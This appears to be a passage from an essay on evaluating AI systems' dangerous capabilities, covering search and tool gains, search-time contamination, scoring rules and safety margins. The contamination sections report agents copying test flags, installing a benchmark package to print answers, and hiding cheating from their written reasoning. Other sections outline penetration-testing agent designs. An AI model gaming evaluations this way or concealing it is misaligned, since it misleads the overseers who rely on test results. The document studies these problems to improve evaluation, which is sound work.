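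The first component is a tool layer that gives the agent reliable connections to 38 security tools. Its written material consists of documentation, a database of known flaws, step-by-step playbooks, and "skills" that combine several tools into one procedure. The second component is a planner that estimates how difficult each line of attack is and drops the hopeless ones. The third is a memory that stores discoveries such as passwords.

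| Set-up | 104 web security tasks | 13 separate machines | Network of 5 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With the planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With the memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer added 14 points on the short web tasks and nothing on the network, where an attacker has to chain many steps across several computers. Deng and colleagues had expected this after reading 200 records of failed attempts by earlier agents. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or used one incorrectly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but forgot earlier discoveries, pursued one path for too long or never moved from exploring to attacking. Better tools fixed most of the failures on the short tasks, but most of those on the network persisted.

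The test was very small, with only five connected computers. The researchers also added the components in a fixed order, so the zero result shows only that the tool layer didn't help an agent that had no planner or memory. If they had removed the tools from the finished agent, it might have lost one or more of its four computers. To separate the effects of two components, testers can run all four combinations: neither, each alone, and both.

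The 14-point gain is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly 1 to 27 points if we treat the two scores as single runs on separate sets of tasks. Averaging over repeated runs and comparing the scores task by task would narrow the interval.

The tool layer combines software with written procedures, so measuring its overall effect doesn't show how much the playbooks add. Testers could isolate the playbooks' effect by keeping all 38 tools and removing only the written material. A smaller experiment came close to this. When the researchers gave an older agent the missing documentation and instructions for its tools, its score on the web tasks rose from 27% to 38%. Replacing its model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 raised the score from 27% to 42%. Adding the written material therefore helped almost as much as moving to a newer generation of model, at least for an agent that used its tools badly.

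Results on two of the 13 machines show how written material and planning work together. On one, the older agent tried 47 times to crack a password and never considered another approach. The new agent got in a different way after looking up documentation that matched what it had found. The documentation helped only because the planner had made the agent stop trying to crack the password and look elsewhere.

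The new agent failed on only one machine, which used a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service, but its searches returned nothing useful and it gave up after three attempts. A paired test would show no gain from documentation on this machine, but that could change as soon as someone publishes a description of the protocol. Before testers treat a lack of gain as reassuring, they need to know whether the model read relevant material and still failed, or whether no such material was available.

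### Hints as a stand-in for search

Testers can imitate information that isn't online yet by putting it in the prompt. AgentCyberRange does this with three levels of hints.

| Level | Attacks on web applications | Attacks inside a company network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The address of the application | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages have flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific known flaws and other weaknesses |

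With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's average success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on web applications and from 31.7% to 46.3% inside networks. Liu and colleagues found that the kind of hint mattered more than the amount. On web applications, most of the six models improved substantially, by up to 21.8 points, when told which pages had flaws. Telling them the type of flaw helped less, and not consistently. Inside networks, a map did little for several models, while details of specific flaws helped more clearly.

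The pattern makes sense if the main obstacle on web applications was finding the right page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that took two steps to reach, but only 11% of those that took six. A hint that gives the page removes that obstacle, but an agent with a map still has to work out which computer to attack first and how to get from one to the next.

These hints are an imperfect substitute for search. A security notice might name a flaw and the page it affects, but no search engine will return a private company's network map. A search would also have found no public notice for 18 of the 110 web flaws, which were undisclosed, or for 36 that the researchers had inserted. But a search can return things the hints left out, such as a detailed analysis of a flaw or working code. The results therefore don't show how much web access would have added for GPT-5.5, which is now several releases old,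 though they do show which kinds of information an evaluator should watch for after release.

Even with the most detailed hints, GPT-5.5 succeeded less than half the time inside networks. In one case that no model solved, agents broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords stored there, which they needed for the next step. Deng and colleagues' agent, built specifically for penetration testing, failed at the same point.

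### Few dangerous-capability tests report both conditions

Most of this evidence comes from general research questions, older models or comparisons that change something other than access. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what evaluators need. It tested 15 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 30 scenarios in which a malicious user wants to alter a protein. It scored each proposal against other scientists' published laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make the altered proteins. A score of 0 matches the average measured alteration, and higher scores mean greater risk.

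Each model first proposed alterations without tools, then could consult six biological design tools and revise its proposals over up to four rounds. On average, the tools improved the results modestly. The average score rose from 0.359 to 0.475, about a ninth of a standard deviation, and the share of proposals in the most dangerous tenth of all measured alterations rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Random choices would produce 10%, so the models already did much better than chance without the tools.

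Gains varied widely around the average. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.207, Claude Opus 5 gained 0.004, and two models got slightly worse. In one scenario, one tool gave strongly misleading evidence. Some models trusted the tools too much and did worse, though most still improved.

Wang and colleagues report that models with low starting scores tended to gain more, and suggest that the tools set a ceiling that the best models had nearly reached. Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean, because a model that scores badly by chance the first time will tend to score higher the second time even if the tools do nothing. To check, the researchers could measure each model's starting score twice, using one measurement to rank the models and the other to calculate their gains.

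In the experiment, models with tools also had several rounds to reconsider, while models without tools had only one chance. The researchers tried to separate the two effects by giving models extra rounds without tools, but the results were too noisy to use. The gain of 0.116 therefore combines the effects of the tools and the extra rounds.

Refusals are another problem. Astra refused two-thirds of the requests, and Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of 90, so Fable's apparent gain of 0.47 is based on only a few answers. The researchers also set reasoning effort to low wherever they could. A developer could learn much more about what the tools add by running the same comparison at full effort on a version without refusals.

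Developers are in the best position to fill this gap, but they rarely publish scores both with and without such access. OpenAI tested deep research with and without browsing in 2025. For Astra, it stated at most one access condition for each test. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI reported a large gain in biology from removing refusals and adding a browser together, so the browser's contribution is harder to judge.

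Running every test twice would be expensive, and pointless for a model that has already crossed a threshold. The second run is worthwhile when the developer wants to claim that a model is below a threshold. On one of the biology tests for OpenAI's Critical threshold, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If it had scored 0.40 without search, one more good source might raise its score to the threshold. If it had scored 0.52 without search, and expert-chosen documents also added nothing, evaluators would have more reason to look for future gains in better scaffolds, specialised tools or extra computing.

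## Telling real competence from answers found online

A model can gain from search by learning how to do a task or by finding the answers to the test. Researchers call it search-time contamination when a model finds the test's questions or answers online while taking the test. This is easy with public tasks because competitors often publish write-ups after a capture-the-flag contest explaining how they solved each challenge, and researchers post whole question sets with the answers attached.

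Training contamination is an older problem, in which test questions or answers get into a model's training data. In the notation P(W, S, R, B), it changes W, whereas search-time contamination changes R. Either problem can occur without the other. A closed-book test prevents search-time contamination, but a model can still recite an answer it memorised in training. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that an agent can look up answers that can't have been in its training data because the benchmark appeared after the model's release.

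Search-time contamination can also look like capability drift. Suppose testers give a model with search the same 50 public tasks at release and again a year later. If contestants have published write-ups of their solutions to ten of the tasks in that year, the model's score may rise by ten even though it would do no better against a new target.

### How often search agents find the answers

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three Perplexity search agents on three public question sets and checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face. Each agent did so for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. The rate was about 1% on a set of short factual questions and between 1.9% and 4.2% on graduate-level science questions. In one case, an agent replaced the result of its own calculation with the answer it had found.

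Because the affected questions might have been unusually easy, the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. So few questions were affected that this changes the score on a whole exam by at most about half a percentage point.

Other sites may also contain answers. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before each test's release, scores fell on two of the three tests. The excluded pages may have included useful new material as well as answers. The date filter could also miss pages with no recorded date.

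Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond a single site and separated three kinds of contamination:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results list pages connected with the test, such as its download page.
- **Question-context leakage:** the agent opens a page that contains the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer.
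- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer.

When an agent called Tongyi Deep Research was tested on six sets of medical questions, only finding the answer itself online reliably raised its accuracy. On one old set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found pages containing the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those right. When it found the question without the answer, it got only 62% right, perhaps because it searched longer on questions it struggled with.

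Even so, copied answers probably explain only a small part of the gain from search on that set. The agent scored 72% without search and 87% with it. Leaving out every question with a leaked answer lowers the score with search to about 85%. The comparison is rough because the remaining questions may differ in difficulty.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That probably overestimates the effect of copied answers. The figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those with no sign of contamination (20.8%), but these are different sets of questions. The agent opened an answer page for only three of the 149, which could have added at most 2 points, unless the detector missed other such pages.

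An agent can also find answers online to questions it could have answered without them. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Contamination matters most on tasks that a model would otherwise fail, because those tasks determine whether it stays below a capability threshold.

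### An agent that nearly doubled its score

A capture-the-flag task is especially easy to spoil because one short string counts as proof of success. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested an existing security agent, D-CIPHER, on 180 challenges from contests held between 2017 and 2023. They ran it with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and allowed each model up to three attempts per challenge, at about $3 each. The agent solved 12.59% of the challenges, and 24.07% when the researchers added a web search tool.

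They then read the logs and counted 71 cheating attempts. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a write-up. On one challenge, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contains all the flags, and printed the one it needed.

The set-up probably encouraged this. The agent's instructions required every plan to start with a web search, and an example plan told it to look for "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues reply that human competitors also begin by searching, and some of the agent's searches were legitimate. On one challenge, it read general guides to common kinds of flaw, then found and exploited the specific flaw on its own. The version without search also solved that challenge.

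We can estimate how much of the gain came from cheating. Three models and 180 challenges make 540 pairs of model and challenge. The 12.59% solve rate without search equals 68 solved pairs, which matches the paper's count of successful attempts. The 24.07% rate with search equals 130, a figure the paper doesn't state. Search therefore seems to have added 62 solves.

If all 71 cheating attempts succeeded, each on a different pair, discarding those pairs would leave 59 solves out of 469, or 12.6%, and the apparent gain would disappear.

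The paper doesn't confirm either assumption. It describes the flags as copied, which suggests that most of the attempts worked, but several attempts could have been on the same pair because the agent had up to three tries. If fewer solves were spoiled, the result changes as follows.

| Solves that depended on cheating | Score if testers discard them | Score if testers count them as failures |
|---|---|---|
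| 71 | 59 of 469 (12.6%) | 59 of 540 (10.9%) |
| 63 | 67 of 477 (14.0%) | 67 of 540 (12.4%) |
| 40 | 90 of 500 (18.0%) | 90 of 540 (16.7%) |
| 0 | 130 of 540 (24.1%) | 130 of 540 (24.1%) |

The comparison with the original agent also needs care, because its 12.6% score covers all 540 pairs. A fair comparison would discard the same 71 pairs from both versions. If the original agent had solved none of those 71, its score on the rest would be 68 of 469, or 14.5%, and search would seem to have slightly hurt performance. If it had solved 30 of them, its score on the rest would be 8.1%, and search would have helped even without cheating. A list of the challenges each version solved would show whether search helped.

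Lee and colleagues also looked for signs of training contamination. They entered two agents without the added search tool, D-CIPHER and EnIGMA, in five live contests in the summer of 2025, before anyone had published solutions. The agents solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of the old ones. Memorised solutions could explain some of the difference, but the live challenges may also have been harder. A website that tracks such contests gave the live ones a higher average rating, 39.6 against 31.6, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes.

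When D-CIPHER was told not to use prior knowledge of the old challenges, its solves with the two models still available fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. We would expect this drop if the models had been reciting solutions, but a difference of 14 could be partly chance, and the instruction may have discouraged them from using legitimate knowledge as well.

None of these scores describes current models, because all three models in the study are old. By contrast, AISI (2026) reports that the two Astra models beat the much more recent Zero Energy range in every run they completed. The correction still matters for a strong model, because a copied flag looks the same in the final score whichever model submits it.

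### Why published cheating rates differ so much

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman published CAISI's review of its old test logs. They used AI reviewers to find suspicious runs and had people confirm the successful cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, the model succeeded by looking up the solution in 0.3% of logs. The figure was 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real bugs in public software. In that benchmark, OpenAI's o3 downloaded newer versions of the software that already included the fix. Both percentages are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

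The UK institute, AISI, published much higher figures in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that all five models tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, which are also lower bounds and ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

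In the same month, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company dreadnode reported even more cheating in *Every Model Cheats* (2026). They gave 22 models web search tools and 23 of the Cybench challenges. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs.

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Success from a looked-up solution | All logs | 0.3% |
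| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | Success from a looked-up solution | All logs | 0.1% |
| AISI, cyber tests | Any attempt to break the rules or go outside the task | All runs of one model | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Any attempt to find the solution online or in the test's own files | All runs | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Success in a run with such an attempt | Successful runs | 37.1% |

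These rates measure different things. CAISI's figures count only successful attempts, and its reviewers found that failed attempts were much more common. AISI counts attempts, including attacks on systems outside the task that don't involve looking up answers. Kouremetis and colleagues count a run as soon as an agent searches for the contest by name, even if it finds nothing. The rate also depends on the denominator, since their 78 successful runs with cheating are 37.1% of the 210 successful runs but 15.4% of all 506 runs.

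The models and tools also differed. CAISI's logs included several older models, such as GPT-4o, that never solved a Cybench challenge by looking up the answer. All four cases it found came from GPT-5 and o3, which had to search by writing their own commands. The models in the dreadnode study were newer and had ready-made search tools.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have discouraged cheating. This doesn't explain the gap with CAISI's figures, because CAISI admits that its Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up flags. We therefore can't conclude from the three sets of figures that cheating became more common between 2025 and 2026. To find out, someone would have to run old and new models on the same tasks with the same tools, and count the same behaviour.

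### When a published solution is part of the threat

Looking up an answer doesn't always invalidate a test. CAISI defines solution contamination partly by what would be available in the realistic setting that the test imitates. Copying a flag from a published write-up counts as contamination because the flag has no use outside the exercise. But a real target may run software with a known, unpatched flaw, and an attacker can often find a detailed analysis of that flaw online, and sometimes working code. A model that finds this material, adapts it and breaks in has done what the attacker wanted, so marking the run as a failure would understate the danger.

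The same distinction applies in biology. A model that finds a published laboratory protocol and explains how to follow it can help a novice do real work, whereas finding the answer key to a multiple-choice test helps only with the test.

Evaluators resolve this conflict differently depending on what they want to measure. In CAISI's tests on known software flaws, a model may download and inspect the software but may not look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model can develop an attack itself, but real attackers don't have to follow it. To match a capable human attacker, UK AISI allowed open internet access in the tests behind its July 2026 incident.

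O'Brien and colleagues objected that, in open-book tests, a person could read the same page without the model. This objection also applies to solutions the model looks up. Testers can measure how much it matters by giving people the page without the model.

Another objection is that public benchmarks overstate how useful published solutions are. Almost every challenge in an old contest may have a write-up, while many real targets have none. A high score from a model with access to write-ups therefore supports a conclusion only about targets that also have them. I think this is a good reason to report such successes separately, but not to discard them.

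### A rule for scoring looked-up solutions

How evaluators treat suspect runs can decide a result. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time the task takes a person. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. According to R&D World, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

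Counting every suspect success as a failure can badly underestimate a model. A model may copy an answer because it is quicker, even when it could have solved the problem itself. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges in the dreadnode study, but only eight of those runs were free of cheating. When Kouremetis and colleagues told it not to look up the solution, it passed 20, all without cheating. Across all the models, that instruction raised the average rate of success without cheating from 26.1% to 36.0%.

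Running the task again with the leaks blocked is therefore better than guessing whether the model could have solved it without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research questions. An improved check flagged 11 answers from a team of agents as unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. For a single agent on the same benchmark, Anthropic marked three flagged answers as wrong without rerunning them, which may have been too harsh.

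Testers can apply the same idea to dangerous-capability evaluations. They first label each success as clean, applied or copied, then report two scores, one for what the model can do without published solutions and one for what it can do with them.

| Label | What the model did | Score without published solutions | Score with published solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Used general material, but no solution to this task | Pass | Pass |
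| Applied | Found a solution and carried it out on the target | Run again with solutions blocked | Pass |
| Copied | Submitted an answer it found, without doing the task | Run again with solutions blocked and the answer changed | Run again with the answer changed |

In a security exercise, testers can easily change the answer by putting a new flag on the target. The old flag then fails, but a model that understood the write-up can still follow it to find the new one. Some knowledge questions have only one correct answer, so testers would need to write a new question of similar difficulty. If they can't, they should leave the original question out of both scores and report how many they dropped.

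Suppose a model passes 45 of 100 tasks with search, and reviewers label 28 of the successes as clean, ten as applied and seven as copied. Testers block the published solutions, change the flags and rerun the 17 applied and copied tasks. The model passes six, so its score without published solutions is 28 + 6 = 34. Testers also rerun the seven copied tasks with new flags and the published solutions available. The model passes four, so its score with published solutions is 28 + 10 + 4 = 42.

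With a threshold of 40, the model would exceed it for attacks on targets with published solutions but not for attacks on unfamiliar ones. With a threshold of 60, testers could skip separating real successes from those that relied on answers found online, because even the raw score of 45 is below the threshold. OpenAI used the same reasoning for deep research when it counted every doubtful success.

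Testers should decide which score determines the classification based on the threat, before they see any results. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices who want to create known threats, so testers should use the score that includes published methods, since the model can offer those to novices. For the part of the Critical threshold about experts developing new threats, they should use the score without published solutions, but the model should still have access to general scientific papers.

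Two problems could bias the result. A model may fail because it wasted its budget looking for a published solution, so testers should also rerun those failures. A developer that wants a low score has a reason to label doubtful successes as copied, so someone outside the team should do the labelling. Any success that remains doubtful should count as a pass.

### Comparing the remedies

Blocking websites is easy and keeps most of the web available, but a blocklist covers only the copies that testers know about. Wang and colleagues found answers on exam-preparation sites and forums as well as dataset platforms. A list of approved sites is stricter. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre now runs coding tests offline and lets agents in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites. The centre had seen agents make good use of documentation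 and a public database of factorised numbers.

Even software installation can leak answers. The D-CIPHER agent found a flag by installing a package, and o3 found bug fixes the same way. Testers can prevent this by using a local package mirror, fixed at a set date, that leaves out the benchmark's own package and later versions of the software under test.

Cutting off internet access entirely doesn't help if the answer is already inside the test environment. CAISI reported that agents found a Cybench flag in a configuration file. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes weaknesses in all four agent benchmarks the models' developers used. Some tasks included the software's later history, which contained the solution, and others had solutions that an agent could find by searching. The developers removed the history and reviewed every run.

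Private tasks address the problem directly, since nobody has published their solutions. They also make it safer to allow search during testing, which matters when the released product will have it. But the answer to a private question can still leak if the question is based on a public source. Wang and colleagues tested an agent from the company Valyu that appears to search selected sources, such as a database of medical papers. It opened no answer pages for 100 medical exam questions, but had a leakage rate of 78% on a test whose questions came from papers in that database.

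AISI's Zero Energy is better protected than most private tests against a model finding the answer online, because its network has no planted route and so there can't be a write-up of the intended solution. Private tests are expensive, though, and outsiders have to trust the evaluator's account of them. Each test also becomes less private as more models are tested on it and more companies handle it.

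Live contests supply new tasks, so evaluators don't have to write them. Lee and colleagues built a system that enters several agents through one team account. It hides each agent's progress from the others, so one agent's success doesn't spoil the challenge for the rest. It passes only the first correct flag to the organisers, which keeps the agents from filling the public scoreboard.

A live contest usually lasts about two days, which leaves little time for repeated runs, and solution write-ups can appear soon after it ends. The next model will face different challenges, so a change in score may reflect the contest rather than the model. Most dangerous biology tasks also have no such contest. Live contests are therefore most useful as a check on an older test. If a model does far better on the old challenges than on new ones of similar difficulty, testers should suspect contamination.

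Transcript review, or reading the full record of each run, is the only one of these remedies that can show what the model did. Testers need it to label successes as clean, applied or copied, though it doesn't prevent cheating. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. Reviewers therefore also need to see the model's commands and searches and the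 pages it opened.

AI reviewers can check far more transcripts than people can, but they miss some cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues used one that often overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added an automatic search for suspicious commands and had a person settle the remaining disagreements. CAISI's reviewers were more accurate when they could compare a transcript with the intended solution. Neither method can detect an answer that the model memorized in training.

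Clear instructions also help. In the dreadnode study, successes that involved cheating fell from 78 to 30 when the instructions forbade it, and to 11 when they listed the banned actions and threatened automatic failure. Some models switched from searching the web to searching the test's own files. Banning published solutions is useful when testers want to measure what a model can do without them, but testers should lift the ban when they measure what it can do with them. Otherwise they will measure how well the model obeys a rule that no attacker would set.

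To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, I would start with private tasks and review every success. I would also block access to known solutions wherever the tasks have public sources. If testers have only public tasks, they should change every flag or answer they can before the first run, which takes little effort and makes simple copying fail.

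## Setting a safety margin for gains after release

Thorough elicitation and careful scoring show what a model could do on the day of the test. A release decision has to hold for months afterwards, while people publish new documents and build new tools. Developers can allow for the resulting gains by requiring a safety margin between the measured score and the capability threshold.

A score just under the threshold leaves almost no room for error. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model passes 55 of 100 tasks. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 65%, so the model's true pass rate may already be over the threshold. The testers may also have missed a better prompt or scaffold. Even if 55% is exactly right, the model could gain the other five points by finding one useful manual after release.

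Let M be the recorded score and T the threshold. An inability argument then needs

M + e + g < T

where e allows for chance and any remaining elicitation gap, and g allows for capability drift before the next test. Without g, the developer can claim only that the model was below the threshold on, say, 1 March. With g, it can claim that the model will stay below the threshold until 1 September, as long as new tools and material add less than g. Choosing g is hard because it depends partly on tools that nobody has built yet.

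### Gains measured in training compute

A ten-point gain on a maths test may represent a very different improvement from a ten-point gain on a biology test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an enhancement.

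1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the enhancement, such as a search tool, and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often only estimate a lower bound from published results. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model that could use a search engine, a calculator and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools were equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 20.

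The paper sorts enhancements into five kinds.

| Kind | Example | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Using a web browser to answer questions | More than 13 |
| Prompting | Telling the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests |
| Scaffolding | An agent that plans, remembers and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on a coding test |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a maths test |
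| Better training data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on maths tests |

Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, puts the typical range at 5 to 30. Adapting a model to an enhancement usually took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model, so many more people could improve a model than could train one. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, and they don't know how much several enhancements add when combined.

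These figures are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, testers could add web browsing or step-by-step reasoning to models that lacked them. Leading models now come with both, so a good test already includes those gains. A developer that tested a model with search and then allowed another factor of 13 for browsing would count much of the same gain twice. To set g, the developer needs to know how much the next enhancements will add.

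METR studied this more directly in 2024 by testing agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering science questions. In a simple scaffold, OpenAI's further training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%, about as large a gain as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR then added tools, improved the prompts and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

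METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. If we treat the two scores as independent, the interval for the gain METR achieved is about 0 to 16 points, and a cautious developer would have to allow for the upper end. METR chose some tasks partly because a similar agent could sometimes do them, which may have led it to overestimate the gains. It may also have underestimated them, since it had limited access to the model, left some obvious techniques untried and didn't focus on dangerous tasks. Specialised work can produce far larger gains than METR's average, as the Naptime scaffold did for GPT-4 Turbo.

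Measurements from 2025 and 2026 also vary widely. Goemans and colleagues cite a method that let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, match OpenAI's larger o3-mini by using more compute on each answer. Some recent comparisons of scaffolds found large gains, and others found almost none. None of these studies tracked a current model's performance on dangerous tasks for months after release. A developer would need that evidence to set g with confidence.

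### A worked example

Developers can convert a compute-equivalent gain into a safety margin if they know how scores rise with effective compute. Effective compute combines training compute with improvements in algorithms, so doubling it improves performance as much as doubling training compute alone.

Suppose a model scores 40%, the threshold is 60%, and earlier models gained 6 points for each doubling of effective compute. All these numbers are invented. For a compute-equivalent gain of G:

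projected score = 40 + 6 × log₂(G)

| Gain after release | Doublings | Projected score | Below 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2 | 52% | Yes |
| 8-fold | 3 | 58% | Yes |
| 16-fold | 4 | 64% | No |
| 30-fold | 4.9 | 69% | No |

The model reaches the threshold when its effective compute has grown about tenfold. How long that takes depends on how quickly enhancements improve. If new enhancements multiplied effective compute by four every six months, the margin would last about ten months, and the developer would have to test again before then.

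The eightfold case passes by only 2 points, so a small error in any input could reverse the result. With a slope of 7 points per doubling, for example, the projected score would be 61%. The 95% interval for a score of 40% on 100 tasks also extends to almost 50%, and a model whose true score was 50% would reach the threshold after slightly more than a threefold gain. Two fivefold gains would each pass separately, but together they could produce a 25-fold gain and a score of about 68%.

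### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that scores rise smoothly, but they may not on a task with many steps, where one mistake ruins the whole attempt. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, it completes the task in 35% of attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds in 82%. A modest improvement in reliability could take it from well below the threshold to well above it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models. Testers can reduce the problem of sudden jumps in scores by scoring each step separately, since the success rate per step may rise more steadily than the rate for the whole task.

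Gains also differ between tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training OpenAI's InstructGPT to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on that task and none on many other language tests. An average across tests would greatly underestimate the gain on following instructions, and an attacker needs an enhancement to work on only one dangerous task. Developers should therefore estimate the gain for each threat separately.

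A test also becomes less informative near its maximum score. If a model already passes 93% of the tasks, a large increase in ability may add only a point or two, and a slope measured in the middle of the range no longer applies. Harder tasks would help, but they take time to write. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether records of correctly solved tasks could be used in the meantime. AI judges compared pairs of these records to predict how models would do on harder tasks, with about a fifth of the error of predictions based on scores alone. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared a few months later. A safety margin based on the same history would probably also have been too small.

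New material is the most serious problem when estimating how much a model gains from search. Training on ten times as much old text wouldn't teach a model a fact published last week, so no value of C′ exists and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. On LiveBrowseComp's questions about very recent facts, models failed almost every time without search but solved more than a quarter with it. A developer could not have predicted this improvement from a slope estimated on closed-book scores.

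Testers can partly deal with this by supplying the likely missing pieces during the test and measuring the margin from the higher score. If documents chosen by experts raised the score of the model in the worked example from 40% to 52%, only 8 points of margin would remain. At 6 points per doubling, a 2.5-fold gain would use up about that much. The experts may still miss an important document.

### Margins in the companies' frameworks

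Anthropic once had a numerical margin and dropped it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the change.

| Version and effective date | Margin | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | A sixfold buffer | Three months between tests |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Unspecified "headroom" | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of better elicitation methods |
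| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | None stated | Six months between risk reports |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had found that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. It relied on rough predictions instead and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because three months had led to rushed elicitation.

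Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, replaced the numerical margin with a judgment. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The phrase covered techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. The margin also allowed for someone stealing the model or modifying it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products. Anthropic measured improvements in elicitation by elapsed time because it had no better metric. If it couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

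Anthropic (2026) replaced this system in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 requires a report on the risks of all publicly deployed models every three to six months. The reports must include evaluation results, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun the tests for each report or specify which future enhancements to allow for. The rules for extra reports concern significantly more capable or riskier models, so a better scaffold for an old model wouldn't clearly require one.

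Anthropic had good reason to abandon a number it couldn't support. But the company could see that its tests fell short because it had a sixfold requirement to compare them with. Outsiders can't compare tests with unspecified headroom. A rough numerical range, published with the reasons for it, would be easier to criticise and correct.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was rewriting it. In some of Astra's biology tests, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. This helps with the elicitation gap but does not allow for tools that appear later. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much such tools could raise Astra's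 scores on the biology tests for the Critical threshold.

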